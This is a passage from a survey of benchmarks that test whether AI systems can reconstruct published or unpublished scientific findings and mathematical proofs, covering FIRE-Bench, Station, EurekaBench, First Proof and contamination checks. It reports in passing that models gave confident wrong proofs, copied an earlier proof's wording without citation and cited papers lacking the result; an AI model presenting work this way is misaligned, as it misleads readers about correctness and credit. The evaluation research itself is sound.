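Scores on later papers are lower but far from zero, so the models were not simply repeating papers they had read. The pipeline's 8.5-point drop doesn't measure memorisation, because the two columns contain different papers. Its score fell from 47.4% to 31.7% in chemistry but didn't change in medicine.

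The 22 March cutoff is an estimate. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, had not published a cutoff, so the testers took the model's release date, 16 July, and subtracted 116 days, the shortest known gap between cutoff and release among the Claude, GPT and Gemini models. If Kimi K3's training data runs later than 22 March, it may include some of the 236 papers. Treating the release date as the latest possible cutoff would be more cautious, but it would leave almost nothing to test, because the testers had collected the *Nature* papers two days before the release.

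### What a matching idea leaves out

One of the matches in *Reconstruction* shows how much of a paper can still be missing. The paper, from 2025, asks how much language models memorise. Kimi K3 proposed training models on random sequences, where there is no pattern to learn and anything the model predicts must be memorised, and then calculating how many bits it stores per parameter. The judges agreed unanimously that this was the paper's idea. (The paper was public well before Kimi K3's estimated cutoff, so the model may have seen it.)

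The proposal contains no results. The paper estimates that models have a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on training hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. It also finds that models memorise until they reach this capacity and only then begin to generalise. To get these results from Kimi K3's summary, a researcher would have to choose the model sizes and amounts of data, decide how long to train, write the code and pay for the runs.

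None of the four benchmarks tests that work. AInstein's proposals are only a few sentences long, and Liu and colleagues point out that ResearchBench isn't designed for detailed hypotheses. A matching proposal contains the idea but not the implementation or the setting. In Zhao and colleagues' speedrun experiments, having the idea alone helped o3-mini little.

A model working from the literature also can't identify which of its hypotheses is true. The tournament in *Reconstruction* rewards the idea that best fits the references, and a wrong idea may fit them just as well. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate its own chemistry hypotheses for validity, novelty, significance and potential, and then ranked them. On average, hypotheses that used two true inspirations ranked 41% of the way down the list, and those that used none ranked 52% of the way down. With so small a difference, a chemist would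 still have to test many wrong hypotheses in the laboratory to find the right one.

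## Rediscovering known findings by running experiments

An agent that can run experiments can test its hypotheses. Several benchmarks therefore give an agent the research question from a published study and compare the agent's conclusions with the study's. The testers withhold the experimental design and the findings, so the agent has to plan the experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results.

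### FIRE-Bench

In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind mainly from 30 papers about how language models behave. They chose studies that used public data and models, needed less than a day of computing on modest hardware, and reported a specific finding backed by a figure or table.

GPT-5 Pro turned each paper into a tree, with the paper's broad question at the top, narrower questions below it, and fully specified experiments at the bottom. Wang and colleagues picked an experiment behind one of the paper's main results and gave the agents the question one level above it. Giving them the experiment itself would have made the task replication.

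One paper, for example, tested how well models answer a question when only one of the many documents in the prompt contains the answer. The agents had to find out how accuracy depends on that document's position. They received the datasets, the measure of success and access to the models being studied. They did not know the published result that accuracy is highest when the document comes first or last and lowest in the middle.

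To score a run, GPT-5.2 splits the agent's conclusion and the paper's account of its finding into claims, each a single assertion such as a trend or a difference. It then checks which claims match. The score is again an F1, which here combines the share of the agent's claims that agree with the paper (precision) with the share of the paper's claims that the agent found (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

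In an invented example, a paper makes four claims: accuracy is high when the document comes first, high when it comes last, and lowest in the middle, and the pattern holds for every model tested. The agent makes five claims. Two are paraphrases of the first finding, and one correctly identifies the middle as worst. The fourth, that accuracy falls steadily towards the end, is wrong, and the fifth, about running time, is irrelevant. Precision is 3/5 = 0.6. Recall is 2/4 = 0.5, because the three matching claims cover only two of the paper's four. F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.55. Without the irrelevant claim, F1 would rise to 0.6, so adding irrelevant claims to a report lowers its score.

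Wang and colleagues report good agreement between the automated scoring and human annotators (an F1 of 0.89), but the check they describe covers only the step that splits text into claims. The standard was loose even for that step. In one example, the annotators paired a claim that accuracy recovers slightly for the last position with a recommendation to put key content first, which omits half of the published finding.

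The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged an F1 of 46.7 out of 100. Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9, and OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with o4-mini. On another ten tasks about computer vision and neural networks, the three agents tested averaged between 13.3 and 30.2. Wang and colleagues didn't test Claude Code on those tasks because they lacked the budget. Most of the experiments date from August 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

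Each agent attempted each task three times, and the results varied widely. On a task about whether models can tell when they are being tested, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1. Two perfect runs and one complete failure would give those figures. On the median task, Claude Code's standard deviation was 37% of its average, and OpenHands's was more than 60%. Someone who didn't already know the answer could put little trust in the conclusion of a single run.

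### Where the agents went wrong

A language model traced each wrong or missing claim to the stage of work where the error began, and Wang and colleagues reviewed its verdicts. They distinguished four stages:

- *Planning*: the agent runs a different kind of experiment from the paper's, or answers a different question.
- *Implementation*: the code is faulty.
- *Execution*: the agent uses too few samples, gets stuck in a loop, or stops before running anything.
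- *Conclusions*: the agent runs the right experiment but misreads the data.

Planning and conclusions accounted for most of the errors. On a task about racial bias in medical predictions, the original researchers removed every sign of race from patients' notes and then added back a single label, so any change in the prediction had to come from the label. According to Wang and colleagues, every agent skipped the removal step, and Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 scored zero in all three runs. But one agent's report, which they reprint, describes removing the racial cues, changing only the label and finding no significant difference. That agent had the right design, but its experiment was weak because it could use only 182 of the model's 500 responses. Agents get no credit for a conclusion that contradicts the paper, however they reached it.

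In another reprinted report, an agent tested whether models improve when they review their own answers. It reported that two rounds of review raised GPT-4o's accuracy on school mathematics from 63% to 97%, and concluded that self-review strongly helps stronger models. The original paper concluded that models cannot yet correct their own reasoning. The agent didn't investigate why GPT-4o scored only 63% before review when GPT-3.5, a weaker model, scored 83%. The low score probably reflects a fault in the experiment, such as a program that misread GPT-4o's first answers.

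Scoring against one paper could also penalise an agent for finding something true that the paper missed. Wang and colleagues checked for this and classed 4.5% to 10.9% of the agents' unmatched claims as plausible alternatives. Most of the others contradicted the paper or were irrelevant to the question.

### Three hidden papers in Station

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used newer models and tested fewer papers in more depth. Their scaffold, Station, runs six agents side by side for 300 rounds. Three use Gemini 3.1 Pro, two use Claude Opus 4.8 and one uses GPT-5.5. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments through a coding assistant, exchange messages and publish papers in an internal archive. One becomes a supervisor and holds the others to a chosen direction for at least 60 rounds. Every 50 rounds, each agent must review its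 work as an outside expert would. None has web access.

The hidden papers were all oral presentations at ICLR in 2025 or 2026:

- *Planning.* A network that learned a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error forms internal plans. The agents received the game and the trained network. They had to discover where the plans are, how the network builds and revises them, and whether altering a plan changes what the network does.
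- *Low-rank structure.* A language model's outputs for one text can be approximated by combining its outputs for other texts. The agents received a trained language model.
- *Memory.* The paper explains how recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store and forget past inputs. The agents received a task, recalling an input after a fixed delay, but had to train the networks themselves.

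Before any run, Du and Chung split the papers' main findings into 33 smaller ones. After each run, a GPT-5.5 agent wrote three reports of about 8,000 words from the agents' records, and another GPT-5.5 agent graded each report three times. A finding counted only if the report stated it and gave evidence for it.

To check the grading, an author of the planning paper assessed six reports without knowing which system produced them, and agreed with the automated verdict on 64 of 66 judgements. Four of the reports came from rival systems that recovered few findings, so many of the judgements were probably easy. Stephen Chung is also an author of the planning paper, so the expert was not fully independent of the study.

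Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates work to others, recovered 15.4%. AI Scientist-v2, which searches through a tree of experiments, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model. Both had at least as much time for experiments as Station. The table compares Station's score on each group of findings with the highest score of any rival.

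| Paper | Group of findings | Station | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plans can be read from the network's internal state | 99.1% | 52.8% |
| Planning | How the network builds and revises plans | 63.9% | 8.3% |
| Planning | Altering a plan changes behaviour | 60.5% | 0% |
| Low-rank structure | The structure exists | 100% | 97.2% |
| Low-rank structure | The same relations hold for new continuations | 92.6% | 13.9% |
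| Low-rank structure | The relations can predict outputs | 18.5% | 5.6% |
| Memory | Linear networks forget gradually | 60.5% | 33.3% |
| Memory | Nonlinear networks forget abruptly | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Memory | Storing more inputs means keeping them for less time | 53.7% | 0% |

Station did worst on findings that need a long chain of work. Its agents found the network's plans but never discovered that it plans both forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets. On the memory task, they often tried to improve the networks' recall, which gives a clear score to aim at, instead of explaining how forgetting works. Running for more than 100 rounds hardly raised the average, which was already 61.2% by then.

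The supervisor and the periodic reviews explain only part of Station's lead. Without them, its score on the planning paper fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, still three times the best rival's 19.2%. The mix of models and the shared archive may also matter, but Du and Chung did not test them separately. For the final reports, the Codex agents were instructed to aim for a "bounded empirical claim", while Station's report writer was instructed to produce a comprehensive paper. The score counts how many findings a report contains and deducts nothing for extra wrong ones, so a broad report has an advantage. Station's 62.7% therefore measures recall and isn't comparable with Claude Code's F1 of 46.7 on FIRE-Bench.

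### Mechanisms that scientists only partly know

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 problems, drawn from six fields, that scientists have partly explained. For each problem, an agent receives a puzzling observation and can experiment in a simulator or similar environment. It then submits a mechanism, consisting of an explanation and a program that makes predictions. Two LLM judges answer 306 yes-or-no questions about whether the mechanisms support particular insights. For a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, the questions include whether the mechanism explains why ice deforms differently under compression and extension.

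This is only partly a rediscovery test. Some questions come from published work, and others from problems that the source studies left open or from experts' suggestions. The scientists' own mechanisms satisfied 69.7% of the questions, so the answer key seems to go well beyond what is known. To keep the known findings from leaking to the agents, Geng and colleagues hid the questions from them and blocked the original publications, and sites that reproduce them, from web search. They could not rule out that the models had seen the studies in training.

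Claude Fable 5.1 satisfied 42.4% of the questions, the most of any agent, and GPT-6 Astra satisfied 29.4%. Their programs predicted test data almost as well as the scientists' did, scoring 47.4% against 48.8%. An agent can therefore predict a system's behavior without finding the scientists' explanation. The 42.4% includes work the agent didn't do, because the judges could run the simulator to see what followed from its mechanism. When they couldn't, Fable 5.1's score fell to 22.7%.

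### What a well-chosen question gives away

In all of these tests, the questions were chosen by people who already knew the answers. Wang and colleagues kept only papers with a non-trivial finding, so when a FIRE-Bench question is whether premise order affects a model's reasoning, the answer is very probably yes. Some questions also suggest the direction of the effect, such as whether adding more model-written detail to simulated people makes simulations of a population less accurate. Codex averaged 88.6 on that question, its second-highest score, but an agent might guess the answer without running any experiments. No agent averaged more than 24.4 on an open question about how fair models are when they allocate resources, though Wang and colleagues also rated that task as harder.

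A question also narrows the agent's search. Suppose a researcher could vary 64 features of a prompt, such as its length, wording or layout, and eight of them affect accuracy. If she tests them one at a time in random order, she needs about seven experiments on average to find any feature that matters, and 32.5 to reach a specific one, such as the position of the key document. A question that names document position removes that search. Wen and colleagues measure hints in bits, and by that measure the question supplies log₂ 64 = 6 bits if all 64 features were equally likely.

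The supplied materials narrow the search further. Station's agents received one trained network and were asked whether such networks form plans and "how do these plans guide their behavior". The second half of the question assumes that the plans exist, and the agents know to look for them in the network they were given. Station's average was lowest on the memory paper, the only one of the three for which it had no trained network. The papers differ in other ways, so the missing network may not be the reason.

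The low-rank results show how much credit a system can get from the wording of the question. The question mentions low-rank structure, and every rival system recovered at least 86% of the findings that such structure exists. No rival recovered more than 14% of the findings about how the relations carry over to new text or what they can predict. But the question also mentions prediction, and even Station recovered only 18.5% of those findings. A hint in the question seems to help most when one analysis can confirm the answer.

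*ResearchClawBench* (2026) gives agents the raw data and related literature for 40 published studies in ten fields but withholds the papers themselves. The best autonomous agent, Claude Code, averaged 21.5 on a scale where 50 means matching the original paper.

Geng and colleagues come closest to measuring how much a question helps. They gave Claude Fable 5.1 the judges' insight questions in advance on two problems. The insight part of its score rose by 32.5 points on a problem about a worm's nervous system and by 15.8 points on one about a fusion reactor. General advice to look for a mechanism that opens up new research added 10.0 and 7.9 points. Two problems are too few for a reliable estimate, and some of the gain may come from knowing what the judges would check rather than from better experiments.

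Researchers could use FIRE-Bench's trees for a cleaner test by giving the same agent a paper's broad question, then a narrower one, then the full experiment, and comparing the scores, but Wang and colleagues ran only one level per paper.

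## Tests on results that had not been published

Most of the tests described so far use published papers, so the testers have to show that the model had not already read the answer. Lin and Sie avoided this problem by using a manuscript that was not yet public. Other researchers have also used unpublished work, including a biological finding, mathematical proofs and whole research projects.

### What an unpublished answer protects against

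The more common safeguard is to use only questions posted after the tested models' training cutoff, as the mathematics benchmark RealMath does. According to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), two similar benchmarks, LemmaBench and arXivMath, also use recent papers because the risk of contamination is high. But testers often have to guess the cutoff, as *Reconstruction*'s testers did for Kimi K3, and a new model with a later cutoff may have seen the existing questions in training. Using recent papers also doesn't stop an agent from finding them online during the test.

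An answer that nobody has published can't have come from the public internet, whatever the model's cutoff, so testers can let the agent search the web as a researcher would. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose this design for *First Proof* because, as they point out, current systems search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether one has solved a problem or found the solution. Their test uses questions that came up in a mathematician's own research, and that the mathematician has answered without yet posting the answers online.

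The protection lasts only as long as everyone who knows the answer keeps it away from AI developers. Before releasing their questions, Abouzaid and colleagues tried them on commercial models with data sharing switched off, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. FrontierMath, another mathematics benchmark, also consists of unpublished problems, but OpenAI funded it and has access to some of the problems and solutions. OpenAI built another test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, from bottlenecks in its own past research. Outsiders never saw the solutions, but because OpenAI trains the models it tests, it has to keep its internal records of them out of the training data.

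An unpublished result may still be close to published work. If it follows from four steps and three of them are in earlier papers, a model trained on those papers only has to supply the fourth. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the earlier papers have already provided most of the bits. Keeping the result unpublished prevents the model from copying all of it, but the model can still copy most of the reasoning.

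### The bacterial gene-transfer question

The best-known test on an unpublished finding concerns pieces of DNA that move between bacterial cells and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They often travel with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, so DNA that gets into a phage's shell can be carried to another cell. One type of these DNA pieces, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal island (cf-PICI), makes its own shells.

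José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues wanted to know why identical cf-PICIs occur in several bacterial species when any one phage infects only a narrow range of bacteria. Their experiments showed that cf-PICI shells can attach to the tails of different phages and so reach the bacteria that each phage can infect. The team had been thinking about the topic for more than ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*.

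Before publishing the finding, the researchers put the question to Google's AI co-scientist. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a group of agents built on the Gemini 2.0 model. Some agents propose hypotheses from the literature and others criticise them. The hypotheses then compete in a tournament, and the system revises them based on the results.

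The researchers gave the system one page of background and two research articles. One article reported the original discovery of cf-PICIs, and the other described a way to find such elements in bacterial genomes. The researchers asked the system what mechanism explains why cf-PICIs, unlike other elements of this kind, are found across diverse species. The system could also search the open-access literature.

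Two days later it returned five ranked suggestions:

1. The shells interact with the tails of a broad range of phages.
2. The elements have ways of inserting themselves into the genomes of different species.
3. They enter cells by a route other than the usual phage receptors.
4. Helper phages and environmental conditions affect how they spread.
5. They use other means of transfer, such as direct contact between cells.

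The top suggestion matched the unpublished finding. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether the company had access to his computer, and according to Google DeepMind it did not.

The New Scientist report on the case, *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, objects that the system had received the team's 2023 paper about the same family of elements. That paper had already shown that cf-PICIs make their own shells and take their tails from phages. The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from many different phages, including ones that infect other species. The system could have combined published facts about shells, tails and the species in which cf-PICIs occur, so the case is closer to mosaic inference than to discovering a mechanism from nothing.

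The question also contained a clue. It asked what is special about cf-PICIs compared with their relatives, and the name gives one answer, since "cf" stands for "capsid-forming" and they form their own capsids (shells). That points to how the shells work, and a shell needs a tail to infect a cell.

Researchers could measure how much the 2023 paper contributed by asking the same system the same question without supplying the paper or letting the system find it online. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, compared the system with other language models. That comparison can show whether the system is better than the others, but not how much of the answer was already in the supplied paper.

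The match was fairly loose. In the summary by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, the top suggestion was to investigate how cf-PICI shells interact with a broad range of tails, whereas the unpublished finding also included the proteins that connect shell and tail. The researchers who had made the discovery judged the match. The case covered only one question, so it can't provide a match rate.

Comparing the system's two days with the team's ten years is also misleading, because the team spent much of its time on experiments that established which explanation was true, while the system only supplied hypotheses. It did rank the right one first, which the systems in the literature-based tests often failed to do, and that would have shown the team which experiment to try first. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues add that some of the other suggestions opened new lines of work in their laboratories.

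Kosmos is another AI research system, and its developers claim that three of its discoveries reproduced findings that were either in preprints or unpublished. Preprints are public, so whether Kosmos reached those findings independently depends on its model's training cutoff and on what the system could look up. The unpublished findings are less likely to have been available to it.

### How First Proof works

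First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians publish the statement of a problem and withhold the proof. The model is told what to prove, and the withheld method is the proof. The organisers have run three batches of ten problems.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone who wanted to | The organisers | The organisers |
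| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three referees per solution, four grades | Two or three referees per solution, scores from −1 to 1 |
| Problems that at least one system solved | At least 6 | 7 | 10 |

Problem statements differ in how much they reveal. One June problem asks for a proof that a certain quantity has a limit of √3, which gives the model the number it has to reach. Another asks whether a certain space is contractible (whether it can shrink continuously to a point), so the model must first work out whether the answer is yes or no. Neither kind tests whether a model would have come up with the question. Abouzaid and colleagues stress that most of the important work in mathematics is finding the right question and the framework for answering it.

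An expert can check a proof, unlike a scientific hypothesis, without knowing how the original author reached it, so a system gets full credit for a correct proof even if it looks nothing like the author's. First Proof therefore measures whether a model can prove a result whose proof is secret, and only sometimes whether it recovers the author's method.

### The February and June batches

In February the organisers posted the problems with encrypted solutions and asked people to share what their AI systems produced. They released the key about a week later, on 13 February. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, public models gave confident proofs for all ten problems in the organisers' own trials, but only two were correct.

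*Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports results from a model that was still in training. OpenAI judged that at least five of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. It had also counted its proof of problem 2 at first, but stopped doing so after the official commentary appeared. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented on them, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems. The result is therefore closer to a pass@k score with human help than to a score for one unaided run.

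Across all participants, the models solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. But some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much the people involved had contributed, so the organisers ran the next test themselves.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June design. Contributors submitted each problem with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. They could not discuss the problems with an AI system unless the provider kept no data, and they agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September. They also recorded in advance what was new in their argument and how hard they thought the problem was.

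The organisers then tried to rule out problems whose answers followed easily from published work. The contributors gave each candidate to several models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a 30-minute limit. Two problems were removed, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. No model solved any of the remaining ten. The batch therefore favours problems that models don't solve in a quick attempt.

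The four systems tested were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds built by university teams. Each had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions, three for each problem. The organisers labelled the solutions with animal names so that the referees did not know which system had written each one.

Each solution received one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. Revisions counted as minor if the referees would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error and would not need to check the correction. A correct proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however badly written it was.

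Across the four systems, seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two grades. Someone who used only one system could have solved fewer, though pooling may not have raised the figure much. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system got six or seven right. The organisers' later figures imply seven for that system, ProofCouncil, and five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Two of the other three problems had a solution that needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on the last one.

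Nature reported that the June batch was the first test to combine research-level problems, answers absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. But the problem about √3 shows that a model can still get a lot of help from earlier papers in such a test.

Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed that problem, which concerns Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. In a 2025 paper, he proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, settling a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he asked for the same limit when triangular pieces of the strip stretch and shrink instead of folding like paper. No published theorem covers that case, so a model could not answer by citing his paper.

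A system could still adapt an earlier argument. Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, and that someone who did not might need years. Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating the earlier proof. Several solutions followed his wording almost line by line and reused his labels without citing him. The central idea of the proof had therefore already been published, although the proof of this statement had not.

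Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems generally did best on problems that resembled published results, with some exceptions. The contributors had needed four to five weeks and a combination of specialists to solve a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation. One system proved the result by a different route that impressed the referees. The systems also found arguments unlike the human ones on two other problems.

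The time people had needed to solve a problem did not reliably predict how hard it was for the models. Larry Guth of MIT estimated that he had spent a third of his working time for two weeks on a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, and that was the problem every system failed to solve. It came from one of his unpublished papers, and solving it required a new way to distinguish two similar questions, one of which already had an answer.

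The referees often complained that the solutions worked out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. Some solutions relied on "standard arguments" for the key claim, and others cited papers that did not contain the result. These solutions therefore left out the part of the withheld proof that was the author's contribution.

### The October batch

For October, the organisers raised the limit on the human proofs to 12 pages and changed the scoring. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), each solution received a correctness score between −1 and 1 and counted as correct if it scored 0.5 or more. A system that submitted nothing for a problem scored zero on it.

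Negative scores for wrong proofs reward a system that can tell when its proof is probably wrong. Suppose a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A system with a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 if it submits, so it does better to submit nothing. In February, by contrast, wrong proofs carried no penalty, so models could submit a proof of every problem without risk.

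First Proof (2026) tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, again for 24 hours each and without human help. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models these systems used.

| System | Built on | Web search | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | The model alone | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
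| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. The problems were different and the scoring had changed, so better models may not explain all of the rise. But the human proofs could now be longer, which if anything would have made the test harder. The cost of a run fell from $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model.

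ProofCouncil's two extra solutions cost about 52 times as much as a run of GPT-6 Astra alone. A more elaborate scaffold does not always help. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than the model did alone.

Siege, a proof-writing scaffold from Anthropic, was the system that made most visible use of the option to submit nothing. It declined five problems and got three of the other five right. That is 60% of what it submitted, compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra, which answered everything. Declining saved Siege from negative scores, but it did not make the remaining answers more reliable than Astra's. (Siege also had no web search, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

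Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run. All of its solutions contained major errors, and it cost about $2,000. The referees found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's leading model of December 2025. Kimi K3 was tested with only one scaffold and no web search, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the model itself, particularly since MerLean did worse than its own base model.

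Attribution remained a weakness. The referees judged that 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations, as did 7 of ProofCouncil's. Without citations, a reader can't easily tell whether a proof is new or adapts published work, as the solutions to Schwartz's problem did.

### Two research projects without a proof to check

A referee can tell whether a proof of a precisely stated mathematical problem is right, but in much other research people have to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions of this kind, using two papers that researchers had submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference and not yet made public. An agent received each paper's central question, and the paper's authors graded its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow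 evaluation.

One question was about how the personas that a language model adopts are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to graphics processors and the open web. It could delegate work to other agents and ask for reviews of its drafts. The testers stepped in three times, to fix a fault in the scaffold, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a clearer rewrite.

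The authors rejected both papers. The one on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the one on tables scored 1. Viet Nguyen, an author of the paper on tables, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed.

The agents handled the engineering, running hundreds of experiments, repairing faulty machines and compiling complete papers. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 collaborators, and nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve. The agents fixed every fault but one, which was in the scaffold.

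The agents also proposed sensible ideas. Both authors said that the hypotheses resembled their own first approaches to the problem. The agents dropped the hypotheses after testing them on small datasets, some of which were made up or chosen by hand. On the personas question, the agent planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours. It got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped after five hours.

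This suggests that a model can most easily reconstruct the authors' first approaches, which a model that knows the earlier literature can probably find there too. What the authors learned by pursuing those approaches for months was not in print, so the agents would have had to learn it by running good experiments of their own. They had the resources to do more, since one agent used just over a third of its budget for model use and the other about 40%.

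Feedback did not change the agents' approach either. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults that the authors later raised. But it listed the serious faults among minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

The grades don't measure reconstruction directly. An agent could have scored well with an answer unlike the authors', or poorly even if it had found their method. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews, and the logs for the one paper that has since become public, so that others can judge.

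Two papers are also too few to represent AI research. Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that require creativity, and they say they do not know how much of AI development depends on such questions rather than on improving a score that a program can measure. Agents have done far better on tasks with such a score, such as the NanoGPT speedrun.

To check whether the scaffold or the model caused the failures, they repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, allowing the same time and budget for model use. That run had nearly all the same failures. They plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

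## Separating reconstruction from memory, lucky guesses and lenient grading

Unpublished results are scarce, so most testers use published papers, and a model can score well on those without reconstructing anything. The paper may have been in its training data, the question may reveal the answer, or the model may guess a result that anyone in the field would expect. A lenient judge may also pass an answer that only resembles the original. Researchers have developed a remedy for each problem and begun to measure how well the remedies work.

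### Whether models gain from having seen a paper

Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026), in *BioStudyBench*, applied the usual protection against contamination, a date cutoff, to biomedical studies that analyse public data. All their papers became public between July and September 2026, after the latest knowledge cutoff reported for any of the eight tested models. They dated each paper by its first appearance anywhere, which excluded 95 candidates with earlier preprints. A date cutoff takes more work than telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date, but the studies they cite found that models given that instruction use the later knowledge anyway.

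BioStudyBench's tasks will stop being safe from memorization once models train on data from after September 2026. Strict cutoffs can also limit testers to old models. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built their main comparison on GPT-4.1 and o3, whose training data ends in June 2024, because all the source papers date from 2025 or later. Testers could use stronger models if they knew that having seen a paper makes little difference to the results.

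ScholarCatalyst tests one early step in research, finding the earlier work that a project needs. Researchers who had led 207 computer-science projects confirmed or rewrote a description of each project's original question, then marked which earlier papers had helped or could have helped. A system receives the question and searches about 191,000 papers. Its score is the share of the marked papers that it places in its top 20.

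To look for an effect of memory, Kim and colleagues compared 23 projects published between February and December 2025 with 23 published between May and August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff, February 2026, falls between the two groups, so it could have seen only the earlier papers. The earlier group turned out to be harder for every system, so the raw scores can't be compared. As a reference, they used a retriever, a program that ranks papers by how similar their text is to the question, and measured how far the agent beat it in each group:

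gain from exposure = (agent − retriever, earlier papers) − (agent − retriever, later papers).

On each project's central question, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the retriever by 0.07 on the earlier papers and by 0.06 on the later ones, so its lead was 0.01 larger on the earlier papers. *Reconstruction* also found lower match rates on later papers, but it had no such baseline, so it couldn't tell whether the drop came from harder papers or from models no longer being able to rely on memory.

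The result is reassuring but rests on little data. The researchers marked about three papers per central question, so each group contains roughly 70 marked papers. A margin of 0.07 amounts to about five papers, and a test this small could easily miss a moderate effect of memory. The researchers could not run this test on Claude Fable 5.1, the other model that beat the retriever, because its June 2026 cutoff falls inside the later group. The test also measures only literature retrieval. A model that has read a paper may remember its method, which the abstract and later discussions repeat, much better than it remembers which earlier papers inspired it.

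*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found no advantage from exposure when models generated research ideas. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, and the study compared the proposals with papers published in 2026. Two of the models finished training before 2026, and their ideas matched those in the 2026 papers about 26% as often as the papers matched one another. For the four newer models, which may have seen the 2026 papers, the figure was about 14%.

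This comparison is weaker than ScholarCatalyst's because its two groups contain different models, which may differ in much more than their exposure. Llama 4 Scout, one of the older models, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from human reviewers.

### Models that know only old text

A model trained only on text written before a certain date can't have memorized later discoveries. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from scanned books in Harvard's library. Talkie, another historical model, has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930. Luo and colleagues mention the "AGI Einstein test" as one use for such models. It would test whether a model with only the knowledge of Einstein's day could arrive at his theory.

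Later knowledge can get into a model even when its training texts are chosen by date. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps and catalogue notes from the scans, but TypewriterLM still gave answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to journals catalogued under the year the series began, which let volumes from decades later pass the date filter. Talkie correctly named the American president of 1936.

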